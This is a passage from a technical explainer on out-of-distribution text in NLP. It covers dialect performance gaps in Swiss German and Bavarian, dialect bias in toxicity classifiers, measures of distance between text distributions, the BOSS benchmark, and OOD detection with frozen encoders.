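The Lucerne version is "Well vell Dienst, wo mer höt bruched, fonktionierted nor met Helf vo Satellite." It has 36 different trigrams. It shares 18 with the German sentence, for a similarity of about 0.30 (18/61), and 17 with the Bernese version, also about 0.30 (17/57). By this measure, the Lucerne sentence is about as close to Standard German as it is to Bernese, so training on text from Bern doesn't necessarily make text from Lucerne in-distribution.

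The words "funktionieren" and "Satelliten" provide 15 of the 23 trigrams that the Bern version shares with the German. Everyday messages have fewer such international words. Blaschke and colleagues also give the example of a voice assistant command, "Zeige alle Wecker" (show all alarms), which is "Zoag alle Wegga" in Bavarian. These share only two of 14 trigrams, "all" and "lle", for a similarity of 0.14. Both trigrams come from "alle", which also occurs in the German for "show all reminders", so the classifier can't use them to identify what the user wants.

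Counting shared characters can match Standard German sentences to their Swiss German translations better than a pre-trained transformer does. *Modular Adaptation of Multilingual Encoders to Written Swiss German Dialect* (Vamvas, Aepli and Sennrich, 2024) tested this by searching for each sentence's translation among 1,997 candidates. A score based on shared character sequences found the right one 90.9% of the time for the Bern dialect and 93.0% for the Zurich dialect. XLM-R, a transformer pre-trained on 100 languages, including Standard German but not Swiss German, reached 60.6% and 75.7%. CANINE, which takes in characters instead of subwords, reached 92.8% and 94.8%, although it hadn't been pre-trained on Swiss German either.

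This suggests that splitting words into subwords causes much of the problem, but doesn't prove it, because the two models also differ in size and pre-training. Working with characters also doesn't help on every task. CANINE labelled the part of speech correctly for 46.7% of Swiss German words, compared with 52.6% for XLM-R.

### Classifying the same sentences in dialect

Blaschke and colleagues trained four multilingual text models on 2,468 Standard German commands to a voice assistant, each labelled with one of ten intents. They then tested the models on German commands and their Bavarian counterparts from two datasets, MASSIVE and xSID. The training commands also came from MASSIVE. These are the average accuracies:

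| Test data | Standard German | Bavarian | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASSIVE | 93.1% | 59.7% | 33.4 |
| xSID | 81.8% | 58.8% | 23.0 |

The change of dialect lowered scores far more than the change of dataset did. Moving from MASSIVE to xSID lowered the score by 11.3 points in German and only 0.9 in Bavarian. Part of the German drop may be due to label shift, because requests to play music make up 37% of the training commands but 9% of the xSID test commands. Requests to book a restaurant make up 1% of the training commands and 10% of the xSID test commands.

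Document type can't explain the gap between the columns, since both contain commands with the same intents. But the xSID translators each translated from English independently, so the German and Bavarian commands sometimes differ in wording as well as dialect.

For Swiss German, Blaschke and colleagues trained the same models to sort SwissDial sentences into ten topics. Accuracy was 54.0% on Standard German, so the task is evidently hard even without dialect. Across the eight dialects it averaged 43.7%, ranging from 40.0% for Bern to 46.4% for Basel. Bern came last even though its version of the satellite sentence was closer to German than Lucerne's, so one sentence isn't enough to rank the dialects. The SwissDial recordings come from only eight speakers, so some of the differences between dialects may be differences between individuals.

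The recordings help show how much of the loss comes from spelling. Whisper, a speech recognition model, tends to transcribe dialect speech as Standard German. Blaschke and colleagues used its largest version to transcribe the Swiss German recordings, then ran the text classifiers on the transcripts. Accuracy rose from 43.7% to 52.7%, almost the score on German text. The topics were the same throughout, so most of the original loss must have come from the form of the text.

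This worked less well for Bavarian. Accuracy on xSID rose only from 58.8% to 61.4%, and Whisper turned "Zoag alle Wegga" into "Zwerg-Olewecke", which is "dwarf" plus a nonsense word. A classifier that used Whisper's internal representation of the sound instead of a transcript reached 72.5%. That fits the subword explanation, because a slightly different vowel changes the sound only a little but can change how the tokenizer splits the word.

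Performance also drops sharply on tasks that label every word. Faisal and colleagues trained multilingual BERT on English and tested it on other varieties. It labelled parts of speech with an F1 of 87.1 on Standard German and 62.6 on Zurich German. In parsing, where the model links each word to the word it depends on, the score fell from 72.7% to 36.8%. But the Standard German and Zurich German test sets contain different texts, so dialect may not account for all of either drop.

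### What is known about larger models

Blaschke and colleagues used text models with about 85 to 300 million parameters, not counting token vectors. They left out large language models because they could not control which labelled examples those models had already seen, and they cite several studies in which smaller fine-tuned models classified text better.

Faisal and colleagues tested Mistral 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, by giving it instructions and five English examples. On sentiment in Arabic varieties and on question answering, it generally did better than smaller models trained without data in the target variety and worse than models trained with it. They described Mistral 7B as close to the state of the art, which hasn't been true for some time. Current models have probably been trained on far more dialect text, and the Bavarian and Swiss German gaps may be smaller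 for them. A test would have to use unpublished parallel sentences, because public ones may be in a large model's training data.

*Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026), the newest Swiss German study cited here, reports a word error rate of 25.6% for a version of the speech recognition model Whisper trained further on Swiss German. Other systems have published rates as low as 12.1%, but the paper disputes the fairness of those evaluations. An error rate of about 25% may be good enough for some classifiers. In the SwissDial experiment, Whisper's transcripts differed from the Standard German text by about 24%, and the topic classifiers lost little accuracy. The two error rates come from different recordings, so this is only a rough comparison.

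### Adapting a model to dialect

A developer doesn't necessarily need labelled dialect texts. Vamvas and colleagues continued pre-training several models on 18 million tokens of unlabelled Swiss German from web pages and tweets. For XLM-R and CANINE, they mixed in an equal amount of Standard German. They then trained the models to label parts of speech using only Standard German examples and tested them on Swiss German.

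| Model | Parts of speech, before → after | Finding translations (Bern), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 52.6% → 86.9% | 60.6% → 91.1% |
| CANINE | 46.7% → 60.9% | 92.8% → 96.4% |
| SwissBERT | 64.8% → 83.2% | 66.1% → 82.9% |

Extra pre-training improved XLM-R's part-of-speech tagging of the Swiss German test texts by 34 points, although the labelled data were still entirely in Standard German. The texts remained just as OOD by the definition based on labelled training data.

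SwissBERT is a language model with a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each of Switzerland's national languages. Vamvas and colleagues added a Swiss German adapter and trained only that part. This achieved 97.5% of the average score they got by updating all of SwissBERT, with 95% fewer weights to train. Combining an adapter with character-level input did much worse, averaging 44.2% across the tasks compared with 77.6% for the ordinary adapter.

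Only one of these tasks, identifying which of four dialects a text is in, assigns a label to a whole text, and the adapted XLM-R had an F1 of only 62.1 on it. None of the tasks is sentiment or topic classification. The gains in part-of-speech tagging make it likely that adaptation would improve those too, but that still needs testing.

Another method adds noise to the labelled German training texts by randomly deleting, swapping or replacing letters, so that the classifier can't depend on every word being in its usual form. This needs no dialect text, but random errors resemble dialect only loosely. In the Bernese sentence above, the ending "-en" becomes "-ä" in all three words that have it, whereas random errors would change a different letter each time.

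In a related experiment, Blaschke and colleagues trained classifiers on automatic transcripts of German commands, which contain speech recognition errors, and tested them on transcripts of Bavarian ones. Compared with training on correct German text, accuracy rose by 5 to 9 points in three of the six combinations of models and fell by 1 to 6 points in the other three. Training with noise is easy to try, but these results are a reason to check it on real dialect before relying on it.

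### African American English and toxicity classifiers

A classifier can misclassify text in a dialect even when its training data includes that dialect. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied tweets in African American English (AAE), a variety with its own grammar and vocabulary. In widely used datasets of offensive language, features of AAE were correlated with the label "offensive". Classifiers trained on these datasets learned the correlation and were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in AAE.

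Part of the problem was in the labels. Annotators who were told that a tweet was probably in AAE were less likely to call it offensive. An annotator who doesn't know the dialect may choose the wrong label, because a word can be an insult in one community and an ordinary form of address in another.

An OOD detector would be little help here. The classifier has met AAE in training, so the text needn't look unusual, and it may be confidently wrong. More AAE tweets labelled in the same way would only strengthen the correlation. These errors also silence people. If a platform wrongly removes 5% of harmless posts in general and 10% of harmless posts in AAE, a person who writes 200 harmless AAE posts a year loses 20 of them instead of 10. (These rates are invented.)

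To find out whether dialect itself causes an error, you need the same content in both the standard language and the dialect. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2023) built *Multi-VALUE* for this purpose. It imitates 50 English dialects by applying rules for 189 grammatical features to Standard American English sentences. One feature is the habitual "be" of African American English, as in "she be working", meaning she usually works. Leading models of the time did significantly worse on the converted texts in question answering, translation and semantic parsing, which turns a sentence into a formal command.

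Converting sentences into dialect with rules keeps the topic, author and document type the same, but no one wrote the converted sentences. Grammar rules leave out most differences in spelling, slang and subject matter, and they may put more dialect features into one sentence than a real speaker would.

Later work suggests that grammar may be the smaller problem for some classifiers. Blaschke and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found differences in sentence structure affect intent classifiers only "somewhat". Accuracy fell by 23 to 33 points on their own Bavarian commands, which also differ in spelling and vocabulary.

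Comparisons of natural text can mix the effect of dialect with that of document type. In tests by Faisal and colleagues, the parsing score was 91.6% on English web text and 50.5% on African American English. But the African American English examples were tweets, so the 41-point gap can't be attributed to dialect alone. A comparison of German news with Swiss German chats would have the same problem.

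### Should a system abstain on dialect?

Some developers might conclude from the OOD label that a classifier should pass dialect text to a person instead of classifying it. A filter that does this would be easy to build for Swiss German. *Overview of the GermEval 2020 Shared Task on Swiss German Language Identification* (von Däniken, Hürlimann and Cieliebak, 2020) describes a competition to separate Swiss German tweets from tweets in other languages. The best of three systems had an F1 of 0.982 on 5,374 test tweets. It found 97.9% of the Swiss German tweets, and 98.4% of the tweets it flagged were Swiss German.

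The result may be a little optimistic. The organisers used an older detector to choose the 10,000 tweets they annotated, so Swiss German that the older detector missed was unlikely to enter the test. They also removed 39 tweets that could have been in either Swiss German or another language, such as "Merci!" and "Viel Spass!" (have fun). You can't say whether such a text is ID unless you know who wrote it.

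The argument for abstaining is that wrong answers do harm. Based on the average MASSIVE results above, a voice assistant would misunderstand about 40 of every 100 Bavarian commands, compared with 7 of every 100 in German. But refusing all Bavarian commands would also lose the 60 it gets right. If 900 of 1,000 commands are in German and 100 in Bavarian, overall accuracy is 89.8%. Refusing the Bavarian commands raises accuracy on the rest to 93.1% but leaves Bavarian speakers with no service.

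Whether refusal is worthwhile depends on how bad an error is. Let a refusal cost 1 and a wrong answer cost c. Refusing every text in a variety on which accuracy is a costs less than answering when

(1 − a) · c > 1

For the Bavarian commands, a is 0.597, so refusal is better if an error is more than about 2.5 times as bad as a refusal. For the German commands, an error would have to be about 14.5 times as bad. Playing the wrong song probably isn't bad enough to justify refusing a Bavarian command, but deleting an alarm that someone needs might be.

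Users and companies may assign different values to c, and abstaining burdens different people in different systems. Users of a voice assistant have to repeat themselves in Standard German. A company that passes dialect messages to its staff pays for the extra work, and its customers wait longer. On a social network, abstaining either leaves abusive dialect posts online, where they harm the people they target, or delays harmless posts while a moderator reads them.

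The other view is that dialect speakers are ordinary users, and their texts belong in the training distribution. The Swiss text messages support this view, because a system that refused dialect would refuse 59% of the German messages among them. Whether a text is OOD depends on the training data, which developers can change.

Most of the work of collecting and labelling dialect text falls on the developer. Labelling takes people who know the dialect, and Swiss German would need annotators from several regions. The licences for SwissCrawl, the web collection that Vamvas and colleagues used, and for the text messages and WhatsApp chats don't allow commercial use. Collecting more text could also harm dialect speakers if it is done without their consent, because much of the missing text is private conversation.

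I find the second view more convincing as a general policy, since abstaining on a whole dialect leaves its speakers with worse service until somebody collects data. Abstention still makes sense for decisions where errors have serious consequences, until tests on that dialect show the classifier is accurate enough. Developers should also report accuracy and the share of refused texts separately for each variety, because overall accuracy can rise when a system refuses some users' texts.

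## Measuring how far a set of texts lies from the training data

New texts may differ from the training data in dialect or date, and researchers commonly measure the size of the difference in four ways: by word frequencies, by how well a language model predicts the new texts, by the distance between embeddings, and by how easily a classifier can tell new texts from training texts. All four compare sets of texts and require no labels for the new texts.

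### Divergence between word distributions

Count how often each word occurs in the training texts and divide by the total number of words. Do the same for the new texts. This gives two probability distributions over the vocabulary, P and Q. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares them word by word:

D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ_w P(w) · log₂( P(w) / Q(w) )

It breaks down if a word in P never occurs in Q, which happens with almost any two collections. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids the problem by comparing each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

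D_JS = ½ D_KL(P‖M) + ½ D_KL(Q‖M)

Suppose the vocabulary is "plot", "film" and "book". Film reviews use the words in the proportions (0.5, 0.5, 0), and book reviews use them in the proportions (0.5, 0, 0.5). Their average is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), so

D_KL(P‖M) = 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.5) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0 + 0.5 = 0.5

The calculation for Q gives 0.5 as well, so the JS divergence is 0.5 bits. It would be 0 for identical distributions and 1 for two sets with no words in common.

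Two real samples never score exactly 0, because chance makes their word counts differ. To estimate how much of a score is due to chance, you can randomly split the training data in half and measure the divergence between the halves, using samples of the same size as in the real comparison.

Word counts don't capture changes in meaning. If reviewers start to use "sick" as praise but use it as often as before, the divergence stays at 0. Word counts also don't capture word order, so "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" have the same counts.

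### Perplexity

Density-based detectors use perplexity to judge single texts, but it works for a whole set too. With a language model trained on the training texts, average the surprise in bits over all N tokens of the new texts:

H = −(1/N) Σ_i log₂ p(w_i | earlier tokens)

Perplexity is 2^H. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/8, H is 3 bits and the perplexity is 8, as if the model were picking each token from eight equally likely options.

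The weakness of perplexity is easier to see if you split H into two parts. If Q is now the true distribution of the new texts and P is the model's distribution, then on average

H = H(Q) + D_KL(Q‖P)

The log of a model's perplexity on new texts is the sum of how unpredictable the texts are in themselves and how far they are from what the model learned. A high perplexity can therefore come from either one. Under a model trained on Danish news, a Danish article full of Latin beetle names and an ordinary Norwegian article might both average 9 bits per token, the first because it contains rare words and the second because it is in a different language.

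A second language model can help to separate the two parts. Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Divergences*, a survey of such measures, describe a version that subtracts the entropy under one model from the entropy under another. Researchers use it mostly to select training texts for machine translation. Suppose a model trained on other articles about beetles needs 8 bits per token for the beetle article, and a model trained on Norwegian needs 5 for the Norwegian one. The differences are then 1 bit and 4 bits, so the beetle article is mainly hard and the Norwegian article is mainly foreign. (These numbers are invented.)

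### Distance between embeddings

An encoder, usually a pre-trained transformer, turns each text into a vector called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings should get similar vectors. The simplest way to compare two sets is to average the vectors in each and take the cosine of the angle between the averages:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

For averages of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the cosine is 0.6 and the cosine distance is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

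Averages can hide large differences. Suppose each embedding is a single number. One set has texts at −1 and 1, and the other has two texts at 0. Both averages are 0, although no text in one set is like any text in the other. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect this because it compares the texts pair by pair:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ come from the first set, y and y′ come from the second, and k measures similarity. With k = exp(−distance²/2), the three averages are 0.57, 1 and 0.61, so MMD² is about 0.35.

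Neither measure can detect a difference that the encoder doesn't represent. If an encoder gives "I would recommend it" and "I would not recommend it" almost the same vector, a sudden increase in complaints like the second will hardly change the distance. Conversely, an encoder trained on little Swiss German may put a Bernese sentence far from the Standard German sentence with the same meaning.

### The error of a classifier that separates the two sets

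The proxy A-distance (PAD) turns the comparison into a classification task. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) gives the steps: label every training text 0 and every new text 1, train a classifier on part of this mixture, and measure its error e on the rest. The distance is

d = 2(1 − 2e)

If the classifier assigns 100 of 1,000 held-out texts to the wrong set, e is 0.10 and d is 1.6. If it does no better than chance, e is 0.50 and d is 0. A perfect classifier gives the maximum d of 2. Some papers, including the survey by Kashyap and colleagues, leave out the factor of 2, so their maximum is 1.

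The formula comes from *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006), which defines the A-distance as twice the largest gap between the shares of the two sets that fall in the same region. The regions are those that a chosen type of classifier can mark out. If the region with the largest gap contains 10% of the training texts and 90% of the new ones, the A-distance is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. A classifier that labels the texts in that region as new is wrong on 10% of each set, so the formula also gives 1.6.

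The two sets need to be the same size. If 90% of the texts come from the training data, a classifier that always answers "training data" has an error of 0.10, and the formula gives 1.6 even if the two sets have the same distribution.

The result also depends on how you represent the texts. Ben-David and colleagues compared financial news with biomedical abstracts, using the same million words of unlabelled text under three representations. They also trained a part-of-speech tagger on the news and tested it on the abstracts:

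| Representation | A-distance | Tagger's error on the abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| All 3 million original features | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| 200 random combinations of features | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| 200 combinations from structural correspondence learning | 0.211 | 21.6% |

Structural correspondence learning is the pivot-word method that Blitzer later applied to Amazon reviews. The random combinations made the two sets look almost as similar as that method did, but by destroying information the tagger needed. A small distance therefore doesn't guarantee a small error, and a better representation needn't reduce the distance. In *Semi-supervised representation learning via dual autoencoders for domain adaptation* (2019), a new representation improved transfer on a spam dataset and a Reuters dataset, though the distance rose on the spam dataset and fell on the Reuters one.

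PAD can also be high for a trivial reason. If every article from one news agency begins with the agency's name, a classifier can perfectly separate those articles from a set that lacks the name, even though deleting that one word might make the two sets nearly alike.

*The Data Representativeness Criterion* (2020) points out that no value of PAD separates "similar" from "dissimilar". The same is true of the other three measures.

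### Why none of them detects a changed labelling rule

All four measures use only the texts, so their values stay the same if only the labelling rule changes, as with the forum's new definition of abuse.

Ben-David and colleagues' theory shows where this problem enters. In outline, and leaving out terms for the size of the samples, they prove that

error on new texts ≤ error on training texts + A-distance + λ

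Here λ is the smallest sum of errors on the two sets that a single classifier can achieve. They assume that one labelling rule holds for both sets and that λ is small. If the texts stay the same but every label flips, a classifier that is wrong on a share e of the old texts is wrong on 1 − e of the new ones. Its two errors always add up to 1, so λ is 1. The A-distance is 0, but a perfect classifier for the old labels gets every new label wrong.

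Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a version of the bound with one term for covariate shift and another for "posterior drift", which is a change in the labelling rule. Estimating the posterior drift term requires labels for some new texts. Kashyap and colleagues accept the same limit, and their experiments assume pure covariate shift.

### Which measures predict a loss of accuracy

Kashyap and colleagues tested 12 measures of distance on about 130 pairs of datasets. The pairs covered part-of-speech tagging, named-entity recognition, and sentiment classification. For each pair, they trained DistilBERT on one dataset and tested it on the other. Then they correlated the drop in performance with each measure.

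| Measure | Parts of speech | Names | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| JS divergence of word frequencies | 0.407 | 0.484 | 0.709 |
| Share of the new vocabulary found in the old | −0.437 | −0.457 | −0.568 |
| PAD | 0.477 | 0.426 | 0.538 |
| MMD (one of four versions) | 0.248 | 0.495 | 0.614 |
| CORAL | 0.349 | 0.484 | 0.267 |
| Cosine | 0.018 | 0.223 | −0.012 |

CORAL compares how the dimensions of the embeddings vary together. Vocabulary overlap has negative correlations because it measures similarity instead of distance.

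No measure was best on all three tasks, but simple word counts did well throughout. For sentiment, the JS divergence accounts for about half the variance in the drop (0.709² ≈ 0.50). Kashyap and colleagues recommend PAD if there are enough texts to train its classifier, and the JS divergence as a strong, simple alternative. They warn against cosine. *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Text Classification via DistanceNet-Bandits* (2020) also found that most measures correlate with performance on a new domain, and that CORAL has the weakest correlation. The CORAL result fits the sentiment column but not the column for names, where CORAL is near the top.

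The exact ranking is uncertain, even though the correlations are given to three decimal places. The sentiment results come from five review collections, which make only 20 ordered pairs. With 20 independent pairs, chance alone produces a correlation above 0.44 or below −0.44 about one time in twenty, and these pairs aren't independent because each collection appears in eight of them. The gap between 0.709 and 0.538 could easily be noise. In the table of part-of-speech scores, the tagger trained on web answers and the one trained on weblogs have practically identical results on all eight test sets, which looks like a copying error. If the same error affected the correlations, the part-of-speech correlations are wrong too. The ranking may also differ for current classifiers, since DistilBERT dates from 2019.

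Kashyap and colleagues then questioned whether each dataset is a separate domain. They used silhouette scores, which are positive if texts are closer to their own dataset than to the nearest other one and negative if they are farther from it. Nearly all the scores were slightly below zero. The clearest exception was a score of +0.02, for JS divergence on sentiment data. A typical text was therefore about as close to another dataset as to its own, and they advise grouping texts by their representations instead of by dataset name.

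### Checking a test set after choosing it

Ulmer and colleagues argue that their English, Danish and Finnish test sets are OOD by comparing them with the training texts in Appendix A.3 of their paper. They compare sentence length, the 25 most frequent words (excluding stop words, numbers and common punctuation), label proportions and perplexity.

The comparisons don't all point the same way. Sentence lengths differed clearly for Danish and Finnish but hardly at all for the English voice commands. The proportions of the labels changed more in Finnish than in Danish. For perplexity, they trained a trigram model, which predicts each token from the two before it, on the training texts of each language:

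| Language | Training texts | ID test texts | OOD test texts | OOD / ID test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 32 | 53 | 120 | 2.3 |
| Danish | 113 | 419 | 524 | 1.3 |
| Finnish | 116 | 1,375 | 1,285 | 0.9 |

The perplexities of OOD texts should be compared with those of the ID test texts. Ulmer and colleagues stress that OOD perplexities lie far above those of the training texts, but the model learned from the training texts and so predicts them unusually well. By that standard, the ID test texts would be OOD too. Compared with the ID test texts, the English commands are clearly less predictable, the Danish tweets moderately less so, and the Finnish OOD texts slightly *more* predictable. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that Finnish is an exception because its long words are built from many parts, so even ordinary text contains many unseen combinations.

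The same paper shows why a threshold would help. Ulmer and colleagues used similar comparisons to argue that smaller samples of their training data still represented the whole. In Danish, those samples had a perplexity of about 250, more than twice that of the full training set. The ratio between the tweets and the ID test texts was smaller, yet they present it as evidence of a difference.

Even so, the check takes little effort and is worth copying. It shows that perplexity doesn't support the Finnish claim, which therefore has to rest on length, vocabulary and source.

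### Choosing test sets by distance and difficulty

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, used measurements to choose the datasets for BOSS, a benchmark for OOD robustness. They built it because they thought earlier researchers had picked datasets by habit and popularity. They criticise *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark with 13 OOD datasets, for this.

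BOSS covers five tasks, each with one ID dataset and three OOD datasets. The ID dataset must be large and diverse. The OOD datasets must come from different sources and differ from the ID data in meaning. Among the candidates that meet these requirements, Yuan and colleagues prefer those on which a model trained on the ID data loses the most accuracy.

For sentiment, they chose Amazon reviews of 29 kinds of product as the ID data. They measured the similarity of the other datasets by the cosine between average embeddings, multiplied by 100, using an encoder called SimCSE. Then they trained T5-large, a pre-trained transformer, on the Amazon reviews. It scored 90.9% on new Amazon reviews and did as follows on the six candidates:

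| Candidate | Texts | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy | In BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSC | product reviews | 86 | 95.6% | no |
| DynaSent | sentences chosen or written to mislead models | 57 | 47.4% | yes |
| Yelp | business reviews | 49 | 89.3% | no |
| IMDb | film reviews | 37 | 92.7% | no |
| SST | sentences from film reviews | 34 | 75.2% | yes |
| SemEval | tweets | 25 | 49.9% | yes |

The two criteria rank the candidates differently. DynaSent is closer to Amazon than IMDb is, but the model's accuracy is 45 points lower on DynaSent than on IMDb. Across all six candidates, the correlation between similarity and accuracy is only about 0.39. Yuan and colleagues give low similarity as one reason for including DynaSent, yet by their measure it is the second most similar candidate. They must really have chosen it because accuracy drops so much on it and because it is the only adversarial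 dataset on the list.

Part of the disagreement comes from the labels. DSC and IMDb have only two classes, while the other datasets also have "neutral", which makes them harder to classify. "Neutral" may also mean mixed feelings in a product review but no opinion in a tweet. If so, some of the model's errors on SemEval come from a change in the labelling rule, which SimCSE can't detect.

### What BOSS found

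In a 2023 study, Yuan and colleagues began by varying the size and training of their models to see whether better ID scores came with better OOD scores. In most cases, OOD scores rose roughly linearly with ID scores, but more slowly. In question answering, OOD scores barely moved until the ID score was high, then climbed quickly. On some tests of whether one sentence follows from another, OOD scores fell before rising. On ANLI, one of these tests, they stayed between about 28% and 38%. Guessing among three labels would give 33%, so that pattern is close to noise level.

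The exception was AdvCivil, a set of toxic comments that Yuan and colleagues made by automatically altering comments from the ID dataset until they misled a model. Models that did better on the original comments did worse on the altered ones. A likely reason is that the models relied on superficial cues that the alterations removed.

They also tried five training methods that should make models more robust. None was consistently better than ordinary fine-tuning.

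Yuan and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with large language models (LLMs) of the time. Given instructions but no examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 85.6% on Amazon, where the fine-tuned model scored 90.9%, and 74.5% on DynaSent, where the fine-tuned model scored 47.4%. The LLMs did better on most OOD datasets, but not all. For example, on WANLI, another test of whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 49.0% and the fine-tuned model 63.3%. Yuan and colleagues warn that nobody knows which of these datasets are really OOD for an LLM, because its pre-training data may have included them.

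*Robustness in Large Language Models*, the 2025 survey, still presents BOSS as a notable OOD benchmark. *aiXamine* (2025), a platform for testing LLMs, instead uses 9,592 sentences adapted from the film reviews in SST-2. Some have single words replaced, such as "do" with "doth", and others are paraphrased in another style. Because the subject and, if the rewriting works, the label stay the same, a drop in accuracy is easier to attribute to style. But few users write "doth", and the test doesn't cover changes of topic or source.

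### Is it circular to define OOD by a fall in accuracy?

If texts count as OOD only when a classifier does badly on them, "classifiers do badly on OOD texts" is true by definition. This objection applies only partly to BOSS, which also considers source and similarity, but preferring difficult datasets still affects its results. The Amazon model averages 57.5% on the three chosen sentiment datasets, a drop of 33 points, and 75.0% on all six candidates, a drop of 16 (about 26 without the two-class datasets). The BOSS figure therefore doesn't measure how much accuracy a classifier typically loses on a new source.

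As with temporal drift, if you define OOD data by accuracy, whether a text is OOD also depends on one particular model. You also can't distinguish unfamiliar texts from hard ones unless you train a second classifier on the new source.

Researchers can define OOD by the difference in distribution, select hard cases if they want to compare models, and report the loss of accuracy as a finding. The argument for defining OOD by the loss of accuracy instead is that users care about that loss, not the number of bits between two word distributions, and that a benchmark on which every model scores 93% can't measure progress, however distant its texts are. This is a good reason to select difficult test sets, but not to change the definition.

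### What a claim that texts are OOD should specify

*On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* only assumes that its test sets are OOD, which leaves readers unable to check the claim. Five entries would be enough to make one checkable. Here they are for the step from Amazon reviews to SemEval tweets in BOSS:

| Entry | Amazon to SemEval |
|---|---|
| Reference corpus | 30,000 labelled Amazon reviews of 29 kinds of product |
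| Property changed | document type, from reviews to tweets; also subject and average length, from 72 words to 19 |
| Properties held fixed | the task and the names of the three labels |
| Measured distance | cosine of 0.25 between average SimCSE embeddings |
| Effect on labels | no new class, but "neutral" may mean something different |

The second entry lists three changes, so we can't tell how much of the fall from 90.9% to 49.9% is due to the document type. The distance also needs a baseline, such as the cosine between two random halves of the Amazon reviews. To check the last entry, people who know the Amazon labelling rule could relabel a few hundred of the tweets. If their labels often differ from the published ones, part of the 41-point fall is concept shift.

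## Which training data count when the model is pre-trained

A classifier built on a pre-trained model has up to three reference distributions: the pre-training corpus, the labelled data for the task, and the instructions or examples in a prompt. For the shift from Amazon reviews to SemEval tweets, the reference corpus was 30,000 labelled reviews. But T5 had already learned from a huge collection of web pages, some of which may have contained text much like tweets.

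### One tweet, three answers

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a language model on labelled IMDb reviews, then prompts it to classify a writer's opinion of a film as positive or negative. The model was pre-trained on web pages up to 2024. The classifier then receives a tweet from 2015: "finally saw mad max, two hours of pure joy".

The pre-training corpus probably contains many posts like this one, so the tweet is ID relative to that corpus. The labelled reviews are much longer and more formal, so relative to them the tweet is OOD in document type. The prompt covers the tweet, because it gives an opinion of a film and "positive" is the right answer. Other texts give other combinations:

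| Text | Pre-training corpus | Labelled IMDb reviews | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 tweet praising a film | ID | OOD (document type) | ID |
| 2015 tweet asking when a cinema opens | ID | OOD (document type, no opinion) | OOD (no label fits) |
| IMDb review of a film released last week | OOD (later event) | OOD only in date | ID |

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, define OOD separately for each stage of training. A text x is OOD for stage k if it is unlikely under that stage's data, for instance if

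p_k(x) < τ_k

where τ_k is a threshold that someone has to choose. Besides pre-training, the stages include training on instructions with model answers and training on human preferences. A coding request in an unusual format might be ID for pre-training but OOD for the instruction stage. The model may then know the programming language but fail to follow the request. Wang and colleagues call a text OOD overall if it is OOD for any stage that matters to the task. For the tweet, that only moves the question, since someone still has to decide whether the IMDb reviews matter.

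A prompt is a distribution only in a loose sense, because two label names and perhaps five examples don't specify how often any text occurs. In practice, "OOD for the prompt" means that none of the listed labels fits the text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the scoring rule as part of the distribution for language models. If the developer decides that mixed opinions now count as negative, the task changes even with the same texts.

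### Detecting OOD text without fine-tuning

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, define ID by the task data, not the pre-training data, but their detector uses a model that has learned only from the latter. They passed each training text through RoBERTa without changing its weights and kept the vector from the last layer but one. They then measured how far a new text's vector lies from the training vectors. One version takes the distance to the k-th nearest training text (KNN). The other takes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

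S(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Here h(x) is the text's vector, μ_c is the average vector of class c, and Σ describes how the training vectors scatter. Suppose each vector is a single number, the two class averages are 0 and 10, and the variance is 4. A text at 13 scores 3²/4 = 2.25, and one at 20 scores 10²/4 = 25. Uppaal and colleagues call the method zero-shot because it updates no weights, but the Mahalanobis version needs labels to compute the class averages.

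They tested nine pairs of datasets. In seven, newsgroup posts were ID and the OOD texts came from elsewhere, such as film reviews, image captions and voice commands. The eighth was IMDb against SST-2. For the ninth, they trained on some classes of the HuffPost news data and held out the others. These are AUROCs for five of the pairs, with "fine-tuned" meaning ordinary training on the ID labels:

| ID data | OOD data | KNN, frozen | KNN, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis, frozen | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned |
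|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroups | SST-2 | 1.000 | 0.973 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Newsgroups | RTE | 1.000 | 0.922 | 1.000 | 0.945 |
| Newsgroups | IMDb | 0.988 | 0.951 | 0.990 | 0.961 |
| IMDb | SST-2 | 0.967 | 0.865 | 0.996 | 0.893 |
| HuffPost, known classes | HuffPost, held-out classes | 0.816 | 0.925 | 0.550 | 0.877 |

With newsgroup posts as the in-distribution data, the frozen network wrongly accepted at most 1.9% of out-of-distribution texts at the usual 95% threshold. Length may make some datasets easier to tell apart, since voice commands and single sentences are much shorter than posts. But IMDb reviews are long too, and the detector still scored about 0.99 on them.

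Fine-tuning made detection worse whenever the OOD texts came from another dataset. One variant's score on RTE fell from 0.955 after one pass through the training data to 0.919 after ten. According to Uppaal and colleagues, the frozen network puts each dataset in its own cluster. Fine-tuning splits the ID cluster into one cluster per class, and OOD texts end up between them.

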